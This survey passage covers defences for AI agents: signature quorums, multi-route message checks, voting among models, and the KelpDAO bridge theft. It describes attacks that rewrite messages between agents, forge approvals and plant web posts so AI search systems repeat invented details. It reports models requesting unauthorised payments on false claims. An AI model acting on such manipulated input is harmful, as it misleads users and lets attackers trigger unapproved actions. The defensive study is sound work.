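A single agent or tool often has to decide whether to act on one message without a group to consult. It can still require a quorum, a minimum number of matching signatures or copies, which ordinary code can count. Two papers from October 2026 use quorums. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that require several parties to sign an approval. MIRROR, a system from Lun and colleagues, sends copies of one message by several routes and compares them.

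### Delivering, signing and acting

Zhu and colleagues' example is a $100 expense claim that the company has not approved, although an agent passes on a message stating that it has. Whether the company pays depends on three separate arrangements:

- **Communication:** which agents can send messages to which others.
- **Authorization:** which people or services may sign an approval, and which combinations of them are enough.
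- **Execution:** which agents can ask the payment tool to pay, and whether the tool checks for a valid approval first.

An agent can have the power to request a payment, sign an approval or deliver one without having the other powers. An agent that delivers approvals may not be allowed to sign them, and an agent that requests a payment can't make the tool pay without proof.

The tool, which is ordinary code, accepts a proof if it passes three tests. The signatures must cover this particular claim and action, the proof must be recent, and the signers must include a combination that the company's policy accepts. Two signatures from the same signer count as one. None of these tests shows whether the company approved the expense.

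### The authority cut

Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut as the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to produce a valid proof of a false claim. This is the size of the smallest combination of signers that the policy accepts. The cut is one if a single signer is enough, and two if the policy requires any two of three.

The smallest sufficient combination sets the cut, however strict the others are. Suppose a company normally requires three signatures but lets its finance director approve urgent claims alone. The cut is then one, because an attacker needs only the director's key.

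The cut also doesn't measure how easily a signer can block a payment. A two-of-two policy and a two-of-three policy both have a cut of two, but if one signer is absent, payments can still go through only under the two-of-three policy.

The number of signers is meaningful only if each signer controls a separate key, honest signers never sign false claims, and the checking code is sound. Counting signatures instead of keys can therefore mislead. *HDP* (2026) describes a protocol that records how a person's authority passes along a chain of agents. To simplify key management, its first version signs every step with the issuer's key. If a record has five signatures, anyone who steals that key can forge all five.

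### Collecting the signatures

The simplest method is to attach a list of ordinary signatures and count the valid ones. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) uses this method for robot software that may need approval from a manufacturer, a customer and a regulator. The robot's software checks each signature separately, then tests whether enough came from trusted publishers.

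A threshold signature combines the approvals into one signature of constant size. FROST, a well-known scheme, builds on the equation s = r + hx from the earlier explanation of Ed25519, where x is the private key. For a two-of-three policy, the three signers hold the shares x + a, x + 2a and x + 3a, where a is a random number that nobody knows. One share reveals nothing about x. To sign, the first two signers proceed as follows, with all arithmetic modulo the order of G:

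1. Each picks a secret random number, r₁ or r₂, and publishes r₁G or r₂G. The sum of these is R, from which both compute h.
2. The first signer computes r₁ + 2h(x + a), and the second computes r₂ − h(x + 2a).
3. They add the results. The terms with a cancel, which leaves (r₁ + r₂) + hx.

This is an ordinary signature under one public key, and neither signer has learned x. FROST adds a safeguard against attackers who run several signings at once. However, the signers have to exchange messages both to create the key and to sign, and the receiver can't tell which two of the three signed. The designers considered a list of separate signatures good enough for these robots.

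The cryptography is probably not the main source of overhead in either case. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes threshold approval for robots controlled by language models, predicts that waiting for supervisors will take longer than checking signatures. Supervisors could approve a class of low-risk actions in advance, but a broad approval that agents can reuse would weaken the protection.

### Requests and completed actions

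Zhu and colleagues tested four models on invented tasks in which an agent could request a protected action (such as a payment), choose a safe alternative (such as asking for confirmation), or do nothing. Each task had two versions that looked identical to the agent, one in which the claim was true and one in which it was false.

In one experiment, the claim was false and the proof was invalid. For 240 cases per model, the table shows how often each model requested the action anyway and how often the tool carried it out.

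| Model | Requested | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column follow from the design, since the tool rejects every invalid proof and the agents couldn't bypass it. The agents' requests are more informative. A model reads a description of the proof but can't do the arithmetic that would expose a forged signature. It can, however, notice an old date, and replaying an out-of-date proof was the only one of ten defects that made at least three of the models much more cautious. After the tool refused a request, the researchers showed the model the true state of the claim, and the model chose the safe alternative in all 257 cases.

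The gate does not protect against a false claim with a valid proof. In a test with Llama, the tool carried out none of the false requests when the attacker had compromised too few signers for a valid proof, and all of them when the attacker had compromised enough. This confirms that the software worked as intended, but it is weak evidence about models in general. Claude and Nemotron did not qualify for the test because of how they behaved in a pilot, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this selection could exclude cautious models.

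An earlier experiment, with only Claude and Nemotron, shows that a model may fail to request an action even when the proof is valid. When just enough signers were compromised to satisfy the policy, Claude requested the false action in 40.0% of cases under a single-signer policy, 33.3% when the policy named two required signers, and 3.3% under a two-of-three policy. But under the two-of-three policy it also requested only 0.8% of justified actions, which would have made the system almost useless. Nemotron requested the action in 40% to 50% of false cases even when no signer was compromised.

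No successful experiment tested delivery, signing and execution together. Zhu and colleagues attempted such a test but excluded it after finding errors in the messages that intermediate agents forwarded.

### Telling a model who made the claim

Developers might hope that a model will use a note such as "verified sender" to judge a claim. Zhu and colleagues attached different notes to the same claim. None of the notes gave anyone permission to act. Each table cell shows how often a model chose the protected action when the claim was false and when it was true.

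| Note with the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, unsigned | 0% / 0% | 50.0% / 56.7% | 98.3% / 95.0% |
| Wording that sounds official | 0% / 0% | 50.0% / 46.7% | 98.3% / 98.3% |
| Verified identity | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 98.3% / 98.3% |
| Out of date or outside the source's remit | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 46.7% / 48.3% |
| Metadata that gives no authority | 0% / 0% | 83.3% / 83.3% | 95.0% / 98.3% |

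A verified identity stopped Nemotron from acting and made no difference to the other two models. In an earlier study, an authenticated message that also delegated authority instead raised the rate of false actions by 33 to 42 percentage points for both Claude and Nemotron, the only models with valid results. The permission in the earlier message may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed. Nemotron's reaction to supposedly irrelevant metadata suggests that it also responds to details of presentation.

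In both studies, a note that changed how often a model acted on false claims changed how often it acted on true ones by about as much. The models could not tell the true claims from the false ones, because the two versions of each task looked the same. A model that acts more readily because of a verified identity therefore makes more correct payments and more wrong ones.

Other experiments find that labels can influence models regardless of the facts. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models a wrong answer that seven other participants agreed on. The models adopted it in 13.3% of cases without labels, 19.6% when the participants were labelled "safety-aligned", and 6.2% when they were labelled as not safety-aligned. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had an orchestrator choose among four subagents, one of which had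 a risky goal. Swapping the labels that showed which subagents came from the orchestrator's own model family nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response. Hiding the labels was the most consistent of the three defences they tried.

Labeling a message's source doesn't always make much difference to whether a model follows it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) gave GPT-4o mini a wrong draft on questions it could answer correctly alone. The model switched to the wrong answer in 26.6% of cases when the draft was labeled as coming from a "teammate", 25.0% when it was labeled as coming from an "unverified tool", and 28.1% when it had no label. The differences were also small for two other models.

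Training models to be more sceptical can also make them ignore good information. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models suggested answers to factual questions. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Sonnet 5 adopted it in 98% of cases but Opus 5 in only 27%, so Opus 5 missed many useful corrections.

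A model may act on a message it distrusts. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), when five models rated a false notice untrustworthy, they still carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases. This is another reason to leave enforcement to ordinary code, as Zhu and colleagues' payment tool does.

### Sending one message by several routes

Zhu and colleagues also varied the route a claim took to reach the agent. None of their 27 comparisons showed a large effect when the final wording stayed the same. When agents along the route could rewrite the message, some models' results changed considerably. Under one signing policy, for example, GPT-5.4's rate of false actions differed by 33.3 points between two routes.

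An attacker can exploit this by rewriting messages. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a language model intercepts and alters the messages reaching one agent in a group. The attack succeeded more than 40% of the time in every setting tested, and more than 70% in most. TLS doesn't prevent this if the messages pass through a gateway that decrypts and re-encrypts them, because whoever controls the gateway can change the text in between.

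MIRROR is designed for this case. With five routes, it works as follows:

1. The sending agent writes one message, and code converts it into a canonical form that includes a timestamp and a sequence number to prevent replay.
2. Three routes carry the message and its SHA-256 hash. The other two carry only the hash, which saves bandwidth.
3. The receiver counts the hashes. If at least three of the five match, it accepts a copy of the message that has this hash. Otherwise it rejects the message.

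Suppose an attacker controls two of five routes and changes a payment from $100 to $900. Those two routes deliver the hash of the altered message, but the other three deliver the hash of the original. At least one of those three also carries the full message, so the receiver can recover it. An attacker who controls three routes has a majority and can make the receiver accept the altered message.

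Anyone who changes the message can compute a new hash that matches it, so the hash alone, unlike an HMAC or a signature, does not authenticate the message. MIRROR protects the message because the attacker cannot change the hashes on the other routes. The hash lets the receiver compare short values and prevents an attacker from substituting a different message with the same hash.

The receiver always requires three matching copies from the five routes, even if some routes deliver nothing. If it required only a majority of the copies that arrived, an attacker who controlled one route could get a forged message accepted by blocking the other four. Ordinary failures count against the same limit as attacks, so with one route down, the system can tolerate only one compromised route.

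### Routes that fail together

Five routes are of little use if an attacker can take over several of them at once. Lun and colleagues therefore divide routes into shared-failure groups, meaning routes that depend on the same provider, region or administrator. The largest group must contain fewer than half of the routes:

| Five routes divided among | Routes lost if the largest provider is compromised | Result |
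|---|---|---|
| One provider (5) | 5 | The attacker controls every copy |
| Two providers (3 and 2) | 3 | The attacker has a majority |
| Three providers (2, 2 and 1) | 2 | Three honest routes remain |

An operator can check this rule before sending messages, but only against the dependencies it knows about. If two of the three providers rent servers from the same company, the 2-2-1 arrangement may really be 4-1 or 3-2, which removes the protection.

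Web certificates already rely on a similar rule. Before issuing one, a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the website, but an attacker who diverts internet traffic near the authority can intercept the check and pass it. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) requires authorities to repeat the check from several places on the internet, since a local diversion is unlikely to affect them all. *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC* (Bonjean, 2026) quotes a rule that has required at least three remote locations since March 15, 2026. The locations that confirm the result must span at least two of the regions into which registries divide the internet. The minimum rises to five locations in December, according to SwissSign, a certificate authority. The regional requirement is easy to check, but it doesn't by itself stop an authority from renting every location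 from one cloud company.

### The tests of MIRROR

Lun and colleagues tested MIRROR with five routes on programming tasks. Attacks never succeeded with one or two compromised routes and always succeeded with three or more. They state that this follows by construction, because the receiver can't accept the altered message until three routes are compromised, after which it always does and the agents behave as if they had no defence. The attack success rate jumped to 100% because undefended agents in this setup followed the altered message every time. The jump would presumably be smaller in another agent framework, where undefended agents followed it less often.

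The result is a useful check on the software, because attacks that succeeded with only two compromised routes would have revealed a mistake, such as a flaw in the counting.

The tests did not show whether real routes are independent. All five routes ran as separate requests to one shared backend, and the researchers chose which ones the simulated attacker controlled. By the researchers' own rule, the five routes count as a single shared-failure group and give no protection against someone who takes over the backend. The researchers also did not measure delays, or how often honest routes would disagree because a gateway had reformatted the text.

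MIRROR has an optional feature that retires routes whose replies differ from the majority, and it counts a late reply as a differing one. An attacker could therefore slow down honest routes until MIRROR replaced them, and so gain a majority without breaking into any more routes.

### Comparison with end-to-end signatures

If the sender signs the message and the receiver has the right public key, the receiver can detect a change even when the attacker controls every route. The attacker can still block the message, but if the sender sends signed copies by five routes, one will get through unless the attacker blocks all five. MIRROR needs three honest routes for the same result.

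MIRROR has the advantage that agents don't need signing keys. Someone has to create, store and replace the keys for each agent, which is difficult when many organisations run the agents. An agent might also reveal its key. Lun and colleagues recommend signatures wherever a system for managing keys already exists. They discuss how MIRROR compares with signatures but did not test this.

Like signatures, MIRROR doesn't help if the sender is wrong or compromised. It would deliver matching copies of a false approval.

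### The KelpDAO theft

A theft in April 2026 shows how the independence of signers and of delivery routes depend on each other. KelpDAO operated a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. Before releasing tokens on one blockchain, the bridge required a signed statement from a verifier that a matching event had happened on the other. KelpDAO required only one verifier, which belonged to LayerZero Labs, so a false statement from that verifier was enough to release tokens (an authority cut of one).

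According to LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), the attacker tricked a developer into installing malware, then altered two of the company's servers from which the verifier read blockchain data. These servers gave false data to the verifier and correct data to the company's monitoring tools. The attacker then flooded an outside data provider with traffic, which left the verifier with only the two altered servers. Although the attacker never obtained its signing keys, the verifier signed a statement about an event that had not happened, and the bridge released tokens worth about $292 million.

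The authority cut assumes that honest signers don't sign false claims. Here the signer was honest but misinformed, so the attacker had to compromise its data sources instead of its key. The verifier also relied on whichever sources still answered, which MIRROR's fixed threshold is meant to prevent. But a fixed threshold would not have been enough if, for example, the verifier had required matching answers from any two of three sources, the two altered servers and one outside provider, because the two servers belonged to the same operator and failed together.

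LayerZero Labs partly blames the loss on KelpDAO, which had reduced the number of verifiers it required from two to one. The Defiant's *LayerZero Admits Mistake in 1/1 DVN Setup Tied to $292M Kelp Hack* reports that the company also admits it should not have let its own verifier be the only one protecting high-value transactions. A second verifier would have helped if it had read the blockchain through other servers, but it would probably have signed the same false statement if it had used the altered ones.

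LayerZero Labs now refuses to sign when it is the only required verifier. It also requires agreement among data sources with different providers, hosting and locations. It is writing a second program for reading blockchain data and plans to sign only when both programs agree.

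## Three models settling prediction-market questions

Prediction markets depend on reliable reports of events in the wider world, much as KelpDAO's bridge depended on reliable reports of events on another blockchain. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if, for example, a bill becomes law by a certain date, and afterwards someone has to decide whether it did. At Kalshi, a US prediction market, staff decide by checking official sources. In May, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested whether language models could do this job, and whether three would do it better than one.

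The test used 1,189 questions from Kalshi markets that closed after April 2025, a date Kota chose so that the models would not know the outcomes from their training. Kalshi's decisions served as the correct answers, and 59% were "no". The models were DeepSeek-V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the description and GPT-4o in the results. Each model answered yes or no and stated its confidence from 0 to 1.

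For each question, a program ran one web search, collected up to ten sources, and gave all three models the same packet. This let Kota compare the models' reasoning without differences in their searches affecting the comparison. But because the models all relied on the same documents, they did not count as three separate sources. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host Saturday Night Live that season. He did, but the sources listed other hosts and didn't mention him, so all three models answered no. If an attacker planted a page among the sources, all three models would receive that too.

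| Method | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 81.24% | 966 |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% | 979 |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% | 980 |
| Majority vote | 82.93% | 986 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% | 992 |
| Debate, then majority vote | 76.11% | 905 |

A majority vote got six more questions right than the best single model, and giving confident models more weight added another six. Differences this small could be due to chance. Debate did much worse than any model alone.

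### What independent judges would have achieved

The usual argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each judge is right more than half the time and the judges make their errors independently, a majority is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as more judges join.

Suppose each of three independent judges is right with probability p. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). With p = 0.82, these are 0.551 and 0.363, which add up to about 91%. With five such judges, the majority would be right about 96% of the time.

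Kota's models fell far short of this because they tended to be wrong on the same questions. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 7 of the 1,189 questions. All three were actually wrong on 114, more than half of the majority vote's 203 errors, and no way of counting the votes could have corrected those.

Missing evidence caused some of these shared errors, and similar reasoning caused others. One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. The packet contained estimates that added up to about $825 billion, but no source confirmed that a bill had become law, so all three models wrongly answered no.

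### The effective number of sources

Error correlation, r, measures how strongly two models tend to be wrong on the same questions. It is 1 if their errors always coincide and 0 if their errors are independent. For Kota's three pairs of models, it was 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69, an average of 0.60.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, use a formula from survey statistics to convert this into an effective number of sources:

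N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Here N is the number of sources and r is their average error correlation. With N = 3 and r = 0.6, the result is 3/2.2, or about 1.4. With the same correlation, ten sources give 1.56 and a hundred give 1.66. The result never exceeds 1/r, which is 1.67 here, however many sources there are.

The formula comes from the variance of the vote share. The share of correct votes is the average of N numbers, each 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. If the numbers are independent and each has variance v, their average has variance v/N. If every pair has correlation r, the variance is v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N instead. The effective number is the number of independent sources that would give the same variance.

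How often the majority is right and how far to trust a unanimous answer both depend partly on how often all three judges are wrong together, which the correlation between pairs does not determine. The first two rows of this table show the extreme cases for three judges who are each right 82% of the time, with r = 0.6 for every pair.

| Pattern of errors | Majority right | Unanimous answers right |
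|---|---|---|
| Whenever two judges are wrong, the third is too | 88% | 85% |
| No judge is ever wrong alone | 76% | 92% |
| Kota's three models | 83% | 88% |

The effective number is about 1.4 in every row, but voting does 6 points better than a single judge in the first case and 6 points worse in the second.

### Shared errors across models and tasks

Because Kota's models all worked from the same evidence, the correlation between them doesn't show how similar the models themselves are. Other studies suggest that models make many of the same errors even when they aren't given the same evidence.

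*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak models with strong ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by comparing models' answers.

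In October, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions to answer without internet access (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026). The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

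The weaker models, some of which scored below 60%, also lowered the vote's accuracy. But their weakness alone doesn't explain the result, since 15 independent judges with the same average accuracy, about 75%, would have reached about 98% accuracy by majority vote. A user could rely on the best model instead of a vote, but may not know which one is best without a set of questions with known answers.

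Choosing models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges, and the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, but that changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate shared errors.

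The correlation between models' errors can also depend on the kind of question. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, including fact-checking and code review. They measured correlation separately for good cases, such as a working program, and bad ones, such as a program with a bug, and found that the two correlations can differ. Models might make unrelated mistakes about working programs but all miss the same bug. An average over both cases would then overstate how much protection several reviewers give against bad code.

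Li and Hai also calculate how accurate a very large committee could be. In their simplest model, each judge's decision depends on a score that combines a part common to all judges with a part of its own. With enough judges the individual parts cancel out, but the common part remains. The majority's error rate then approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where p is one judge's accuracy, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the judges' scores. This ρ differs from r, which is the correlation between their errors. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, close to the average Li and Hai measured between open models from different families, even an unlimited number of judges would be wrong about 14% of the time. One judge would be wrong 20% of the time. Asking the same model again helped even less, because the median correlation between repeated samples was 1.00.

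Combining different models can help more when the task is to estimate a number. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked small models to roughly estimate quantities. Averaging the answers of five models from different developers gave a smaller error than the best model alone, because some overestimated where others underestimated. On questions with a single right answer, a vote among the same five models did worse than the best model.

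### A claim that voting tolerates high correlation

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, January 2026) proposes having several agents do each small step of a task and vote on the result. It calculates that 13 agents, each wrong 5% of the time, would meet its target of 3.4 errors per million steps if their errors were independent. It also states that a group of 11 could tolerate an error correlation of about 0.99.

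This contradicts their own bound for correlated errors. With correlation ρ, defined here in the same way as r above, they show that the error rate is at most

(1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρ × (error rate of one agent)

At ρ = 0.99 and an individual error rate of 5%, this is about 4.95%, almost the same as for one agent. The mistake appears to be in the next step, which rearranges the bound to find the largest acceptable ρ. The resulting formula gives 1 − ρ instead. With the correct formula, 13 agents would be certain to meet the target only if the correlation were below about 0.00005. Eleven agents would miss it even if their errors were independent.

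Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, much lower than in the other studies. Even at that level, their bound allows up to about 4,000 errors per million. The real rate could be lower, but their theory doesn't guarantee the 3.4 per million they are aiming for. They acknowledge elsewhere that voting can't correct a bias shared by all agents.

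### Why debate did worse

In Kota's debate, each model first answered alone. It then read the other two models' answers and reasons, and could change its own answer before the final vote. Kota attributes the low accuracy to confidently wrong models persuading others to abandon correct answers.

Kota's figures show that persuasion cannot be the main cause of the drop of about six percentage points. Only 88 of 3,567 answers changed, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers. The models were already only 75% to 76% accurate in the first round, before they had read one another's answers.

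The first-round prompt differed from the one in the voting test. For example, it told the models to decide "based only on the evidence provided" and asked for detailed step-by-step reasoning. These differences may explain the drop, but Kota did not test the prompts separately, so the result is weak evidence about debate itself.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran a better controlled comparison in October. Three copies of a small model either debated a question or reconsidered it for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers. They repeated this with three different models. Debate raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points compared with a vote on the first answers, though the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. Debate also made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than reconsidering alone did.

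Debate also made the copies much less independent. On questions where they had at first disagreed, three copies were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reconsidering alone. When a debating model changed its answer, it had often settled on the new one before writing any reasoning of its own. Batra and colleagues tested this by forcing the model to choose immediately after it had read the other answers. In about half to two-thirds of the changes, it already chose the answer it would later give.

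Other work is divided on whether debate improves accuracy. *Debate or Vote* (2025) finds that simple majority voting accounts for most of the gains that researchers had credited to debate, and *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that debate always reduced accuracy on a set of commonsense questions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) summarises one theory in which debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions, and another in which debate among similar agents leaves their expected accuracy unchanged. Kota cites an earlier experiment in which debate raised accuracy on arithmetic from about 70% to 95%, and suggests that debate works better when agents can check each step of an argument.

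Another option is to examine the point where the agents' reasoning diverges. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a specially trained model compare the evidence on each side of that point. The method was about 3.2 points more accurate than majority voting on average, and it recovered some correct answers that only a minority had given. It would not help with Kota's 114 unanimous errors, because no model had the right answer.

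### Agreement as a filter

Voting barely improved Kota's results, but the pattern of votes was a good guide to which answers were reliable. The table divides the questions by whether the models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91.

| Votes | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 97.87% right (563 questions) | 75.42% right (415 questions) |
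| Two against one | 56.52% right (46 questions) | 58.18% right (165 questions) |

A market could automatically accept the 563 answers in the top left cell, which cover 47% of the questions, and send the remaining questions to a person. Only 12 of those 563 answers were wrong. If the market accepted every unanimous answer, people would have to decide only 211 questions, but it would accept 114 wrong answers.

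Much of this benefit comes from filtering by confidence. Accepting every higher-confidence answer, whether or not the models agreed, would have given about 94.7% accuracy on 51% of the questions. Also requiring agreement removed 20 of the remaining 32 errors. Kota set the confidence cutoff and measured accuracy on the same questions, so the filter might be slightly less accurate on new ones.

Disagreement among the models is a useful reason to call in a person, but agreement is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of models. In Kohli's main test, unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time and disputed ones 63.1%. If the nine models had made their errors independently, almost no unanimous answer would have been wrong.

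The filter works best on answers the models give before discussion. On 58 questions in Kota's debate, the models agreed only after reading one another's reasons, and they were right on just 56.9% of these. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, 94% to 99% of the groups that disagreed at first were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, so unanimity no longer helped much in telling easy questions from hard ones.

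The number of votes required should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the refund example, paying a false claim may be worse for agent B than delaying a genuine one, which is a reason to require unanimity. Li and Hai found that setting the threshold this way reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with a simple majority, even when they treated the judges as independent. Accounting for correlation brought the total reduction to about 16%. They also warn that if models' errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than it appears, because every model may have missed the same problem.

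## Planted and copied sources on the web

Kota's three models could not correct a mistake in the search results they shared. An agent that runs its own web search has a related problem, because the pages it finds may be copied from one another or all planted by one person.

### What three agreeing pages are worth

Suppose agent A tells agent B that a supplier has gone bankrupt. B gives this a 1% chance of being true, searches the web, and finds three pages that report the bankruptcy. Assume a page has a 90% chance of reporting a real bankruptcy and a 10% chance of reporting a false one, so a page is nine times as likely to make the claim if the claim is true.

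A 1% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 99, and each independent page multiplies the odds by nine:

| Independent pages | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 2 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 3 | 729 to 99 | 88% |

If the second and third pages are copies of the first, they would repeat its claim whether or not the claim was true, so the probability stays at 8%.

B usually doesn't know which case applies, and even a small chance of copying greatly weakens the evidence. If there is a 10% chance that all three pages are copies of one report, the probability of bankruptcy is only 41%. If the chance of copying is 50%, the probability falls to 14%. Three independent pages would all make the same false claim only once in a thousand cases, so when a false claim appears on three pages, copying is the most likely explanation.

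A planted page is even weaker evidence. Someone who wants B to believe in the bankruptcy will publish the page whether or not the bankruptcy happened, so the page leaves the probability at 1%.

Most copying is innocent. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies they examined came from news agencies, licensed content or newspapers with the same owner.

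### A test with planted posts

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested planted pages on ten AI systems that search the web: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao. In March they asked each system 120 questions and recorded which sites it cited. On average, ordinary users could post on about 13 of a system's 20 most-cited sites.

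In one experiment, the researchers invented ten harmless topics, such as products, foods and places, and published three posts about each on sites that the systems often cited. Each post contained made-up details, such as an unusual phrase or number, that the researchers could recognise in an answer. They then asked all ten systems three questions about each topic every day for a week.

Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated a made-up detail. Nine of the ten topics appeared in the answers of at least one system, and the most widespread appeared in those of eight.

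These figures count any answer that repeated a detail, even if it warned that nothing else supported it. The invented topics were also easy targets, because the web contained no honest pages about them. In an earlier experiment, the researchers planted posts about an invented concept and about a widely discussed technology debate. Once a system had cited a post, 32.2% of its later answers about the concept repeated a made-up detail, compared with 3.5% for the debate. The topics differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that existing coverage gives some protection.

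The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In each of five matched comparisons, a single post on an often-cited site appeared in answers before a similar post on a rarely cited one. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted site had no effect within a week.

The researchers also paid a marketing company $14 to promote an invented research topic. The company published 13 posts within 28 minutes. Within another hour, Doubao cited one of them and repeated its made-up details. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

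Smaller tests had similar results. In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on a personal website that ranked Germain first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Google and ChatGPT repeated this within 24 hours, according to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. In March, Chinese state television reported a test that used more than a dozen articles about a nonexistent wristband. Two AI models began to recommend it within hours, according to China Daily, or within days, according to Caixin Global (2026).

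### Changes since the tests

Liu, Hong and colleagues reported their findings to all ten companies. Six acknowledged the report and said they would consider it. Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search engine, though Google says this only clarifies rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*.

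In August, NPR and the news-rating company NewsGuard tested AI systems on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. This is encouraging, but state propaganda is probably an easier case than an invented product, because journalists have often already published corrections that a chatbot can find.

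### Repetition and source quality

Metales and colleagues tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented news outlets. The table shows how often each model accepted a claim as true. The last column gives the results when a note told the model that all three copies came from one news-agency story.

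| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two smaller models ignored the note marking reports as copies and treated the copies as strong confirmation. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but rejected too many claims, including true ones. Three copies of one story provide no more evidence than one report, so it should have accepted about 64% of the claims. An attacker could exploit this excessive distrust by labelling true reports as copies. These are older models, and newer ones may do better.

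The models accepted claims no more often when the reports came from Reuters, AP and BBC News than when they came from invented outlets. By contrast, *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) reports that an earlier study of 13 open models, *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), found that the models did prefer credible sources, but that repetition could reverse this preference. The earlier study also found that telling models to consider credibility weakened the effect of repetition but did not remove it.

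*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested agents that search the web and write long reports. How often they adopted a false conclusion depended on the planted document's style and apparent authority, and adding more documents made little difference. This need not contradict the other results, because if a system already accepts a single report, as Gemini 2.5 Flash usually did, more reports can have little further effect.

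The way software presents a page also affects how much weight models give it. Liu, Zhou and Wang gave four small models the same 160 words of evidence as either one record or four. Splitting a single source into four records shifted the models towards its answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. A search tool that cuts one long page into several excerpts could therefore make the page look like several sources.

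### Answering from each page separately

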